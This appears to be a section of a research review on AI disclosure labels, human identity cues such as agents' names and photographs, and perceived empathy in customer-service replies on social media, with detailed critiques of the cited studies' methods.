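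A label can also help if readers are already wondering who wrote something. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about the origins of research abstracts that had no disclosure. Adding a disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust.

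In the customer-service study *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants who didn't know they were dealing with a chatbot gave lower satisfaction ratings than any other group. They also expressed more negative emotion than they reported feeling, which the researchers call strategic behaviour. They may have exaggerated their annoyance in the hope that a sympathetic employee would make an exception. If so, hiding the chatbot's identity encouraged customers to spend effort on a tactic that wouldn't work.

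Evidence from real purchases is more complicated. Choi, Ghose and colleagues' *When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales platform in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each user to see either no summary of a car's customer reviews or one of six versions. Each version listed either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, and named AI, a human editor or nobody as its source. Each of the seven groups had roughly 21,800 users.

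| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label led to more appointments than no label, but only about half as many purchases. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases. A general distrust of AI can't easily explain both results.

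Choi and colleagues suggest that users took the AI's summary more seriously because they assumed it had processed all the reviews. They think the strengths persuaded users to see a dealer, while the weaknesses put them off spending around $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the label hurt sales because people trusted the summary more. Purchases were rare, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

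Purchases were higher with the human-editor label for both kinds of summary, though the evidence is weak for summaries that included weaknesses. This resembles the advantage for human replies in the food-delivery experiment. But a summary of other people's reviews contains no apology or promise, so we can't predict from the summary experiment how customers would react to an AI label on a company's reply.

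### Why disclosure can lower trust

The most extensive evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust concerns people at work rather than customer service. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments involving supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds, among others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew AI had been used.

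One explanation is that people expect AI to be less competent. This fits the sales calls, where customers judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and had to decide how long to listen before they knew how good it was. It also predicts a smaller penalty among people who think well of AI. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop among customers with prior experience of AI, and Schilke and Reimann found a smaller but nonzero one among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Low expectations are a less convincing explanation for the health-care result, because a reader can see the whole thank-you message and there isn't much in it for AI to get wrong.

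Lack of effort explains the thank-you message better. Customers may value a reply partly because somebody took the time to write it, and they learn from a label that nobody did. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which labelling creators as AI users made them seem less qualified and less hard-working, but didn't change how far readers trusted the quality of the text. Readers can therefore respect a company less for using AI even when they find nothing wrong with the text.

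Effort can't be the whole explanation, however. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann tried softer disclosures, saying that AI had only proofread a text or that a person had reviewed it. If only effort mattered, people should hardly mind AI that just tidies up an employee's work.

Readers may also find AI insincere. "We're so sorry" normally implies that someone regrets what happened, and software feels no regret. That would explain why ratings of human apologies rose after the reveal in the food-delivery experiment. If so, an AI label should lower ratings of an apology more than ratings of a message about opening hours. Researchers could test this by labelling both and comparing the drops. The effect may be smaller for company apologies, because many customers already assume that these come from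 a template and don't believe the company is sorry.

The last explanation is that people feel deceived when they find out. If so, being exposed by someone else should reduce trust more than admitting AI use, and this is what Schilke and Reimann found. But deception can't explain why people trust someone less for being open from the start. The explanation also fits poorly with the sales calls, in which telling customers later made the drop smaller. If resentment were the main cause, telling them later should have made it larger. Customers who were told later had already heard the sales pitch, which favours the explanation based on expected competence.

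Schilke and Reimann combine several of these ideas in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They propose that disclosing AI use first makes a person's way of working seem unusual, then makes the person seem less committed and less authentic, which lowers trust. People raised all three concerns in written interviews, and an experiment with imagined scenarios and a replication both produced results that fit the proposed order. But the order is still an assumption, as it was in the survey model of trust and purchase intention by Jesus and colleagues.

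If the penalty arises because AI-written replies are unusual, it should shrink as they become common. Schilke and Reimann suggest in The Conversation (2025) that a workplace where people see AI use as normal and legitimate might reduce the penalty. But companies can't control what customers consider normal, and surveys so far show more AI use without more enthusiasm for AI service.

### Who should disclose, and in what words

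In the health-care experiments, people reacted less negatively when the provider disclosed its own use of AI than when the review platform attached a tag to the reply. This was particularly true of consumers who considered themselves knowledgeable about generative AI. Villanova and Mousavi think these readers may take a platform's tag as a sign that the company was less open than it could have been. Readers who know little about AI may notice only that AI wrote the reply.

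This resembles the finding that exposure by a third party reduces trust more than disclosure does, but a routine label is a milder case. Nobody has caught the company lying, and on some platforms readers can't tell who was responsible for the label. TikTok's virtual-assistant notice and X's "Automated" label probably both look to customers like the platform added them. A company that wants credit for being open may have to state in the reply itself that it is automated.

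UC San Diego Health tells patients when AI helped write a message. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, its notice says that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. Unlike a bare "AI-generated" tag, the notice tells the patient who is responsible for the content. Schilke and Reimann's tests of softer wordings give reason to doubt that such a notice removes the trust penalty, though a named doctor might reassure patients more than an unnamed reviewer would.

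AI assistance can improve replies as well as speed them up. In *Blending minds and machines in service operations*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 879 participants judged how staff, AI or a combination of the two replied to reviews. For negative reviews, AI drafts refined by experienced staff produced the most satisfaction and the strongest intention to book. For positive reviews, replies from experienced staff alone did best. These results are compatible with a disclosure penalty, because a better reply can lose some trust when it is labelled as AI-assisted and still be rated higher overall.

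Explaining why the company uses AI might also help. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment in which an AI agent phones people to arrange appointments for a large technology company. The agent gives its name and the purpose of the call, and in one version it adds a sentence justifying the use of AI. The experiment will test this wording on real calls with a language model, which the older phone experiments couldn't do.

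A company may lose less trust by staying quiet about its AI than by disclosing it, even if exposure is the worst outcome. Suppose trust in a shop falls by 4 points if the shop discloses its AI and by 6 points if someone else exposes it. If the shop stays quiet, the average loss is 6 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, which is less than 4 points if that chance is below two-thirds. A company that cared only about trust and thought exposure unlikely would therefore have a reason to say nothing wherever the law allowed it. Schilke and Reimann argue that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly.

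AI-written replies are easier to recognize when they are public than when they are private. A single reply may not show that AI wrote it, but anyone can scroll through a shop's last two hundred replies and notice that it used the same phrase, such as "truly heartbroken", for several different minor complaints within the same minute.

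## Do customers engage more when they believe a person is replying?

Customers probably do engage more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. When Southwest Airlines' agents began signing their Twitter replies with first names, more customers wrote back, and more of those conversations ended with the problem solved. When T-Mobile showed its agents' photographs, complaints to its account fell slightly. Both findings come from natural experiments with real customers on social media. But people wrote the replies before and after each change, so the studies measure the effect of identity cues (signs of who is replying) and can't show how customers respond to AI.

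### First names at Southwest Airlines

On 16 March 2018, all of Southwest's agents switched from ending each Twitter reply with a two-letter code to ending it with a first name. In *The Value of Humanization in Customer Service*, Gao, Rui and Sun found no announcement of the change on the airline's website, on its Twitter account or in the news, so customers are very unlikely to have timed their complaints around it.

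The researchers collected conversations customers had started in the month before and the month after, and kept about 8,200 that began with a question or complaint. They counted a customer as engaged if the customer wrote again after the agent's first reply. For those who did, a hired annotator read the whole conversation and judged whether it was resolved. Software measured verbal aggression, mainly from swearing.

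Gao and colleagues estimated the effect by pairing Southwest conversations with similar ones at American, Delta or United, and then pairing Southwest conversations from before the change with similar ones from after it. The share of customers who followed up rose from 40% to 45.4%. Among those customers, the share whose conversation reached a resolution rose from 52% to 62%.

Out of every 100 customers who got a first reply, 40 wrote back before the change, and about 21 of them reached a resolution (52% of 40). After the change, about 45 wrote back and about 28 reached a resolution (62% of 45.4). Seven more resolutions per 100 first replies would be a large gain from a change as small as signing "Tom" instead of "TM".

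Gao and colleagues thought customers could become more or less aggressive when they believed a person was replying. A customer who wants a refund may push harder against a person, who can feel pressure, while one who is only venting may not want to swear at Tom. They found no clear change in aggression, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out. A second tool, which rates how toxic a text is, gave the same result. Either tool could miss a sarcastic post like Dana's about her two left boots.

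### How large was the effect?

The paper's estimates differ widely, and the matched conversations give only one of them. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the same starting point of 40% follow-up and 52% resolution, or about 21 resolved conversations per 100 first replies.

| Method | Rise in follow-up (points) | Rise in resolution among those who followed up (points) | Resolved per 100 first replies, after the change |
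|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | 2.2 | 1.0 | 22 |
| Matched conversations, looser match | 4.4 | 7.6 | 26 |
| Matched conversations, closer match | 5.4 | 10.0 | 28 |
| Before and after, one month each side | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29 |
| Before and after, three weeks each side | 11.8 | 8.2 | 31 |
| Before and after, two weeks each side | 22.6 | 20.8 | 46 |
| Before and after, one week each side | 22.6 | 28.1 | 50 |

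A synthetic control is a weighted average of other companies, chosen to match the company being studied before a change and used to estimate what would have happened to it without the change. Here the average combined American, Delta and United, so the estimated effect excludes any rise they shared with Southwest.

There may have been such a shared rise. As a check, Gao and colleagues treated the other airlines as if they had also made the change on 16 March. Follow-up appeared to rise by 2.6 points at American, 2.7 at United and 0.7 at Delta. None of these rises was statistically significant, but those at American and United were larger than the synthetic-control estimate for Southwest. Subtracting American's rise from Southwest's one-month rise of 8.4 points leaves about 6 points.

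That subtraction is a rough difference-in-differences. Gao and colleagues decided against a proper one because they judged that the other airlines violated the parallel trends assumption. They cite average follow-up before the change, which was 10.9 points lower at Delta and 4.3 points lower at United than at Southwest. But a gap between two companies doesn't violate the assumption if it stays the same size, and American's average was almost identical to Southwest's.

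The largest estimates come from the shortest periods. Researchers sensibly shorten the period so that fewer other events can interfere. But the model also fits a straight-line trend over time, and it is hard to tell a trend from a sudden jump in two weeks of data. Suppose 36% of customers wrote back in the week before signatures were added and 41% in the week after. If the model estimates that this share was otherwise falling by 2.5 points a day, then without the signatures it would have fallen 17.5 points over the seven days between the midpoints of those weeks. The estimated effect of the signatures is then 22.5 points, although the share rose by only 5.

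Something like this probably happened. One of the paper's other checks appears to use every conversation from the month before the change, when 1,315 of 3,513 customers (37%) wrote back. Subtracting these from the full sample leaves 1,943 of 4,701 customers (41%) who wrote back in the month after. Without any adjustments, follow-up rose by about 4 percentage points. For the signatures to have added 22 points, something else must have sharply reduced follow-up in the same weeks, and it is hard to think what.

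Gao and colleagues also ran the one-week version on a false date, 8 March, when nothing had changed, and found a rise of 20.6 points. They took this as reassuring because the result wasn't statistically significant, but its standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically varies by chance, was about 20 points. A test that can show a 20-point effect when nothing has changed isn't much use for ruling out false effects, and it makes the real one-week estimate look less trustworthy too. A rise in follow-up of between two and eight points fits most of the evidence.

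### Customers who stop writing

The resolution figures are weaker evidence than the follow-up figures because they cover only customers who kept talking. If an agent's first reply contains the answer, a satisfied customer may not write back. In this study, that customer counts as not engaged and is excluded from the resolution rate.

The signatures may also have changed which customers wrote back. Suppose 40 of every 100 customers would have written back anyway, and the signatures made no difference to them but led 5.4 others to write "thanks Tom, that worked". Visible resolutions would rise from 20.8 to 26.2 per 100 customers, and the resolution rate among those who wrote back from 52% to 58%, although the agents hadn't solved any more problems. This could account for about 6 of the 10 points. The other 4 are well within the margin of error, which is about 9 points either way because the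 estimate is based on only 409 matched observations.

### Photographs at T-Mobile

T-Mobile's agents had already been signing their replies with a name or initials. On 22 February 2017, the company replaced the logo beside each reply with the agent's photograph, full name and a short biography, using a feature Twitter launched that day. John Legere, then T-Mobile's chief executive, described the staff as "a team of real people. Not Bots!"

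Cheng and Pan, in *I'm Not a Chatbot*, compared T-Mobile with AT&T, Verizon and Sprint, whose agents kept the company logo. They collected 105,286 dialogues that customers started in the three months before and after T-Mobile's change. To identify complaints, they labelled 1,500 tweets by hand and trained a program on them. About 85% of the tweets it flagged were real complaints.

The share of complaints at T-Mobile fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other carriers. Tweets also became more positive by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 99, a small change given the standard deviation of 37.

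The journal version, *Unveiling the Human Touch* (Cheng, Pan and Hirschheim, 2025), has similar results. Tulane University's *New study shows how personal profiles transform social media customer service* (2025) reports that complaints fell by 1.1%, or seven or eight a week. About 23 more tweets a week expressed thanks or received likes, an increase of 3.4%. Both figures imply a total of roughly 680 tweets a week, so the percentages are probably shares of all tweets. The drop in complaints is about one a day, which few of the more than 200 people on T-Mobile's social media team would have noticed.

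Complaints fell by 4 points among women but rose by 1.2 points among men. Cheng and Pan inferred gender from profile pictures using facial recognition software, which worked for about half the sample. They report a fall of about 5 points for women, but that number is the difference between the women's change and the men's. They had expected a stronger response from women because women tend to express emotion more openly, which could explain a smaller fall among men but not a rise.

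Another possible explanation for the overall fall is that some customers moved their complaints to private messages. According to T-Mobile's account on the website of Khoros, a software company, each agent's new profile card included a button that opened a direct message. Complaints sent that way would be missing from the study's data, and about one customer a day switching to direct messages would be enough to account for the whole reduction.

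### Why four companies are too few

Cheng and Pan report that complaints fell by 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.1 points, but that standard error greatly understates the uncertainty.

Customers of the same carrier experience the same network failures, price rises and advertising, so a thousand tweets about one outage contain much less information than a thousand unrelated tweets. Researchers usually account for this by clustering the standard errors by company, which allows for links between all the tweets about one company. In effect, they have as many independent pieces of evidence as companies. The method works well with dozens of companies. With four, only one of which made the change, researchers have very little evidence of how much carriers' figures diverge for ordinary reasons, and the calculated standard error is often far too small.

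The reported standard error of about 0.1 points is almost certainly too small. Even if every dialogue were independent and T-Mobile had half of them, chance alone would give a standard error of about 0.6 points. Cheng and Pan ran the same model on the months before the change to check for parallel trends, and there the standard error was 1.6 points. That check used a little over half of the data, which should make the standard error about 1.4 times as large, but it was 16 times as large. With a standard error of 1.6 points, a fall of 1.3 points can't be distinguished from no change. The check could also have missed an earlier drift as large as the effect.

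When a study covers only a few companies, researchers sometimes pretend that each one in turn made the change, and check whether the company that really did stands out. But even if T-Mobile had the largest fall of the four carriers, it would have a one in four chance of doing so by luck. Collecting another 100,000 tweets from the same carriers wouldn't change that. The Southwest study has a similar weakness, because only one airline made the change, and only once.

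### What customers read into a name

Both teams later ran randomised experiments, which avoid this problem. In *The power of identity cues in text-based customer service*, the journal version of the airline study, Gao, Rui and Sun (2023) found that names mainly affected customers who had been unsure whether the agent was human or had suspected it wasn't. This is good evidence that belief about who is replying matters, because someone who already assumes the agent is a person learns little from a first name. These cues also increased trust and perceived empathy.

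Cheng and colleagues ran their experiment on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants who saw a personal profile were more satisfied than those who saw a standard one, and more likely to express gratitude. They also thought the agent was warmer and more competent, which seemed to explain part of both effects. How human the agent seemed helped explain gratitude but not satisfaction. In Hicks's article for Montana State University, Cheng said that "simply seeming human isn't enough for satisfaction". Because the experiment randomly assigned profiles but not impressions of the agent, it is stronger evidence that personal profiles have these effects than of what causes them.

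On Twitter, delays did more harm when customers could see an agent's face than when they saw a logo. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to customers' higher expectations. AI brand agents seldom keep anyone waiting, so at a company that uses them, the problem would mostly arise when employees take over a conversation and need time to look into it.

An agent's name can also suggest their gender. Ke, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *She?*, returned to Southwest's signed replies and inferred each agent's gender from the first name. Customers were more likely to continue a conversation with a woman than with a man, and their next tweet to a woman was more negative but less intense. The comparison is fair only if Southwest gave each request to the next free agent regardless of gender, as the researchers assumed.

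The employee's ethnicity also matters. Chung, Jung and colleagues, in *Two-Sided Impacts of Service Provider's Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, ran a field experiment with 2,710 customers of an online complaints platform in Turkey. Customers were more satisfied when they could tell that the employee belonged to the ethnic majority, and minority customers were less satisfied when the employee came from their own group. The pattern may differ elsewhere, but showing employees' names exposes some of them to prejudice, whereas a company can give an AI agent whichever name customers respond to best.

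### Staff may work harder under their own names

The same researchers found another possible reason for the results on Twitter. In a larger field experiment with 75,041 customers and 1,280 employees at 672 companies, they randomly varied whether customers could see who was handling their complaint. Employees answered more complaints, and answered faster, when they knew customers could see their identity, according to a summary by Temple University's Fox School of Business (2026). The improvement was greatest among inexperienced employees with many colleagues, who would otherwise have been hardest to hold responsible for a poor answer.

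Southwest's agents may have reacted the same way when their names went onto their replies. Gao and colleagues controlled for how quickly agents replied, how much they wrote, how polite they were and whether they asked for a direct message, but these controls can't show whether an agent spent an extra minute looking for a better flight. If some of the improvement came from extra effort, customers' beliefs explain less of it. Naming an AI agent Tom wouldn't produce that part of the gain, because software has no reputation to protect.

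### Giving real AI agents a human touch

To separate the effect of belief from that of performance, Noah Castelo and his team told people in some of their experiments that the chatbot they were dealing with was human. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) reports that what people believed about the agent influenced how they rated the service. In one experiment, a bot that was far faster than a person overcame the bias against bots. The research covered coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies, not social media.

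Companies that disclose their AI can't make customers believe a person is replying, but they can still give the agent a name and a friendly manner. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent test of this approach. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. All the participants knew it was AI. The most humanlike version had a human icon and a local first name such as Alex. It wrote informally, varied its response time, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and a neutral, factual style.

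People sent more messages to the most human version of the chatbot, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they didn't trust it more. In a game with real rewards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the average was practically the same for both versions. The study had enough participants to rule out all but a small difference.

Part of the rise in engagement may have come from longer messages rather than the cues themselves. The chatbot wrote more in the human version, although nobody had instructed it to, and people who receive longer messages may write more back. The human version also combined the name with the icon, the tone and the delays, so the effect of the name alone is unknown.

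The lack of extra trust makes sense when compared with the T-Mobile experiment, where a real person's profile made the agent seem more competent. With GPT-4o, human cues made the chatbot seem more human but no more competent or intelligent. Customers may reasonably think that a named employee can do things such as waive a fee, but the name Alex gives them no reason to think the same of software.

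The results also differed by country. In Brazil, the human cues increased engagement and reported trust. In Japan, people who chatted with the version with the human name and style but no added warmth reported less trust and were less inclined to use it again. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences are tentative. The conversations were also about favourite dishes, so the results may not apply to customer-service complaints.

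A less human agent may even be better after something has gone wrong. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes a study in which people dealt with either a text chatbot or a voicebot after a service failure. In some situations they responded more favourably to the chatbot, and they reported more relief. Septianto suggests that typing is slower than speaking and gives people time to calm down. If so, the benefit comes from typing and doesn't show that customers prefer a machine-like agent. Customers on social media already type their complaints, so they would get this benefit whether or not the agent has a human name.

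Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would answer this question for social media, in which a company randomly adds a human name to some of its AI agent's public replies. Cheng suggests testing whether a virtual agent or avatar could have the same effect as a real photograph. Gao draws a firmer conclusion from the Southwest results. In Gies College of Business' *The Power of Identity Cues in Text-Based Customer Service* (2023), he says that "customers still want to talk to human beings", and he favours having AI draft replies for employees. That may be good advice, but the Southwest results only compare employees with and without names, so they can't show how well AI-drafted replies would do.

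### When customers take employees for bots

Customers' doubts about who is replying have become a problem for employees. In *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, Landymore summarises Bloomberg's interviews with call-centre workers at Concentrix, an outsourcing company. Jessica Lindsey said callers often shout for a representative when they are already speaking to one. She sometimes coughs or giggles to show that she is human, but many callers hang up anyway. A colleague said customers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI, and one questioned him for 20 minutes about topics such as his hobbies.

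These few people's experiences on the phone don't show how common the problem is on social media, but the causes they describe would apply there too. Callers had often gone through an automated system first, so they were already annoyed and expected another machine. The workers also had to read from a script. An employee who pastes the same approved apology under 50 Facebook comments gives readers just as little sign that a person is replying.

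Signing with a first name ought to help more now than it did in 2018, since more customers are presumably unsure whether a person is replying. But the name is informative only if AI agents don't also use one. Suppose software writes half of all company replies, and 90% of employees sign with a first name. If only 10% of AI agents do the same, a signed reply has a 90% chance of coming from an employee. If 60% of AI agents do, the chance falls to 60%, only slightly above the 50% chance for any reply. X forbids bots to impersonate people, but it is less clear whether a first name under an AI-assisted reply counts as impersonation, because an employee has approved the reply.

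## Does an AI reply that sounds empathetic earn trust?

Sounding empathetic probably doesn't earn an AI reply trust by itself. Readers often rate AI-written replies as more empathetic than replies written by people, but the little research that also measured trust found no clear gain. Most recent experiments concern personal troubles such as a break-up or a bereavement, not customer service. The evidence from social media comes from employees' replies to complaints and from two AI systems from 2017 and 2018 that were trained on such replies.

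### What people rate when they rate empathy

A company can recognise a customer's emotion, express concern about it and act on it. An AI brand agent replying to Dana's post about her two left boots recognises her annoyance if it treats "love my new boots" as sarcasm. It expresses concern if it says it is sorry her order arrived wrong, and it acts if it arranges for a right boot.

Perceived empathy is how much a reader feels that a reply shows understanding and concern for their situation, and it doesn't cover action. Dana can judge from the reply whether the shop seems to want to help, but not whether anyone in the warehouse has packed a boot.

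The usual questionnaires have the same limit. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked whether the writer of a piece of advice seemed to detect the other person's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to have felt something similar (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage empathetically (motivational empathy). The questions did not cover what the writer did next.

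### Two systems that learned from Twitter complaints

*A New Chatbot for Customer Service on Social Media* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that IBM researchers trained on nearly a million Twitter conversations between customers and the agents of more than 60 brands. The researchers found that over 40% of the requests were emotional, and that the system was about as good as human agents at showing empathy. But more than half of the requests were not emotional, and customers who only want a fact, such as a shop's opening hours, don't need sympathy.

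*Touch Your Heart* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes another system, which let its operator choose the tone of its replies. The researchers trained it on over 1.5 million Twitter conversations involving 62 brands. To learn which tones were worth imitating, they first took 500 conversations at random and paid people to score the tone of every message from 0 to 3. They then compared the tone of each agent's reply with the change in the customer's tone from one message to the next.

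When a reply scored one point higher for empathy, the change in the customer's satisfaction was 0.59 points more favourable, and frustration fell by an extra 0.12 points. Enthusiasm, which the researchers call a "passionate" tone, was associated with a 0.39-point gain in satisfaction. Politeness was associated with a statistically doubtful gain of 0.09 points.

These figures are less reliable than they look. In the full dataset, 87.6% of conversations consisted of one request and one reply, so a random sample of 500 would include only about 60 in which the customer wrote again. Agents also tend to apologise to angry people, who have the most room to calm down. If a customer's next post is milder, the apology will look effective even if the customer would have calmed down anyway.

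To control the tone, Hu and colleagues looked for words that were more frequent in strongly empathetic replies than in others. They found 28, including "sorry", "understand" and "inconvenience". The list for enthusiasm had 19 entries, including "great", "definitely" and the exclamation mark. The researchers then tagged every reply in the training data as −1 if it contained a word from the empathetic list, +1 if it contained one from the enthusiastic list and 0 if it contained neither.

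The system's encoder turned the customer's message into a list of numbers, and its decoder used those numbers to generate a reply one word at a time. During training, the researchers attached the tag to the decoder's input at every word, so the decoder learned which wording went with which tag. Afterwards, they could set the tag to −1 to get an empathetic reply to any message.

The operator set the tone, so the system did not have to detect whether the customer was upset. When one customer asked whether a bank charged overseas transaction fees, the empathetic setting produced "Hi what happened? Anything I can do to help?"

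For the final test, the researchers generated an empathetic, an enthusiastic and a neutral AI reply to each of 500 new requests. They mixed these with the human agents' real replies, and five people scored each of the 2,000 replies from −3 to +3. The AI's empathetic replies scored higher for empathy than the human replies. But the human replies scored higher for helpfulness than any of the AI versions, and changing the AI's tone didn't significantly affect how helpful its replies were rated.

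In one exchange in the paper, a customer complained that a website was down and said they really needed to buy a chair. The empathetic AI reply apologised for the inconvenience and asked for an account or phone number. The human agent also apologised, but told the customer that the site was working again.

Current AI brand agents can look up an order or a service notice, which neither of these systems could do, so the old helpfulness scores don't show how helpful AI is now. But raters could rate a reply as both more empathetic and less helpful, so a company still can't assume that higher empathy scores mean better service.

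### Personal support: AI's lead and the cost of a label

Since then, psychologists have compared human and AI replies mainly in personal support, and AI nearly always does better. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of this research. In one, all 19 effects favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people judged replies to other people's experiences and found AI more compassionate than trained crisis responders. AI kept its lead when participants knew who had written each reply.

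Labels did more harm in an experiment where people received replies about their own lives. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave participants a reply written by either AI or an untrained person, and separately varied whether they labeled it as AI or human. AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out, according to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*.

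If that result carried over to companies, disclosing that AI wrote a reply would remove AI's advantage, but customers would still feel about as heard as they would with a reply they knew a person wrote. However, the human writers in the experiment had no training, so a good support team might do better.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a similar pattern in health advice. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies about half a standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' replies. They also gave higher ratings to replies they believed a physician had written. They gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's replies that were falsely labeled as a physician's.

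Festor and colleagues report a milder effect. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, an early-2024 language model. They chose the pieces that earlier readers had thought most human. In the first experiment, 641 participants read advice labelled as human, as AI or not at all. In the second, 500 participants saw a human or AI label, this time with an icon and a reminder on every page. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5.

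| Rating | AI-written advice ahead by (first, second experiment) | Effect of label, first experiment (p-value) | Effect of label, second experiment (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Detects emotions | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.195 | 0.04 |
| Shares emotions | No clear difference | 0.316 | 0.002 |
| Motivated to engage | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.012 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that they found only limited evidence of a penalty for the AI label. They counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.01, which leaves two penalties, both in the second experiment. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, all four ratings in that experiment would show a penalty. In the first experiment, average ratings were also lower under the AI label than under the human label in every comparison. The better reading is that the label did some harm, more clearly when participants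 couldn't miss it.

The harm was still smaller than Yin and colleagues found. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered overall quality ratings by 0.31 points, about half the 0.59-point lead that AI-written advice had. People may be less bothered by AI when they read about someone else's problem than when they have just described their own, which would also fit the results for third-party judges.

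The researchers excluded nearly a third of participants in the first experiment because they failed to recall their instructions correctly. A customer scrolling past a small "Automated" label probably gives it even less attention than participants gave their instructions.

Another recent study is less encouraging for companies. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 participants hold online text conversations designed to bring strangers closer. Participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

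Involving a person may not remove the penalty for using AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 participants rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI or from both. The "human + AI" label lowered perceived empathy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, almost the same as the label for AI alone. This fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned a human reviewer, although people may be more forgiving of AI replies about products than about their health.

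### A well-liked formula

Part of AI's success seems to come from a fixed way of writing. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 3,265 replies by six language models with 1,290 replies by people, all to posts by Reddit users who wanted support. They broke down each reply using a list of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing the post, validating the person's feelings, giving advice or asking a question.

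Most AI replies followed the same order. They alternated between paraphrase and validation, sometimes after a line such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", then moved on to advice, information and more paraphrase. In the first of the paper's two studies, this pattern fitted between 88% and 92% of each model's replies, but only 61% of replies from people. A longer version fitted 83–90% of AI replies and covered most of their text.

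Readers in that study rated the three models' replies higher for empathy than the human replies, with averages between 4.14 and 4.20 compared with 3.71. A formula can work well on somebody who sees it once, and a person in distress may not care that thousands of others have received the same sequence.

The formula looks repetitive on a company's page, and it doesn't suit most complaints. The three models in the first study asked a question in at most 11% of their replies and offered help of their own just as rarely. But Dana's shop has to ask for her order number and offer to replace the boot. A reply that instead told her that her disappointment was completely understandable would be more likely to annoy her.

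AI brand agents won't necessarily follow the template. The researchers asked the models for emotional support, and a company can give its agent different instructions. But the finding suggests that an agent may follow the template if a company tells it only to "be empathetic".

### People rate AI higher and still choose a person

In most of these experiments the researchers decided who would answer, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In three of their four studies, people imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and got a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, they described events from their own lives and later received replies written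 for them. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human reply | AI ahead in ratings by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% of the time | 0.89 points |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and people selected for empathetic writing | 62.1% | 0.18 points |
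| 4 | 148 | Members of the public, about participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 points |

The ratings are for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. AI's lead shrank to about a fifth when the human replies came from better writers, so much of the large lead in the first two studies was probably due to mediocre human replies. A company that compares its AI agent with its own staff could find a large lead or a small one, depending on how good the staff are and how much time they have.

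The preference of 57% to 62% is a share of choices, so it isn't directly comparable with the 85% of people who chose a person in some customer-service surveys. It may also be lower because participants picked from two decks up to 20 times and may have tried the less attractive one out of curiosity. Nobody had to wait longer for a human reply, but Festor and colleagues describe a study by Rubin and colleagues in which participants were willing to wait significantly longer for human advice when they could have had AI advice immediately.

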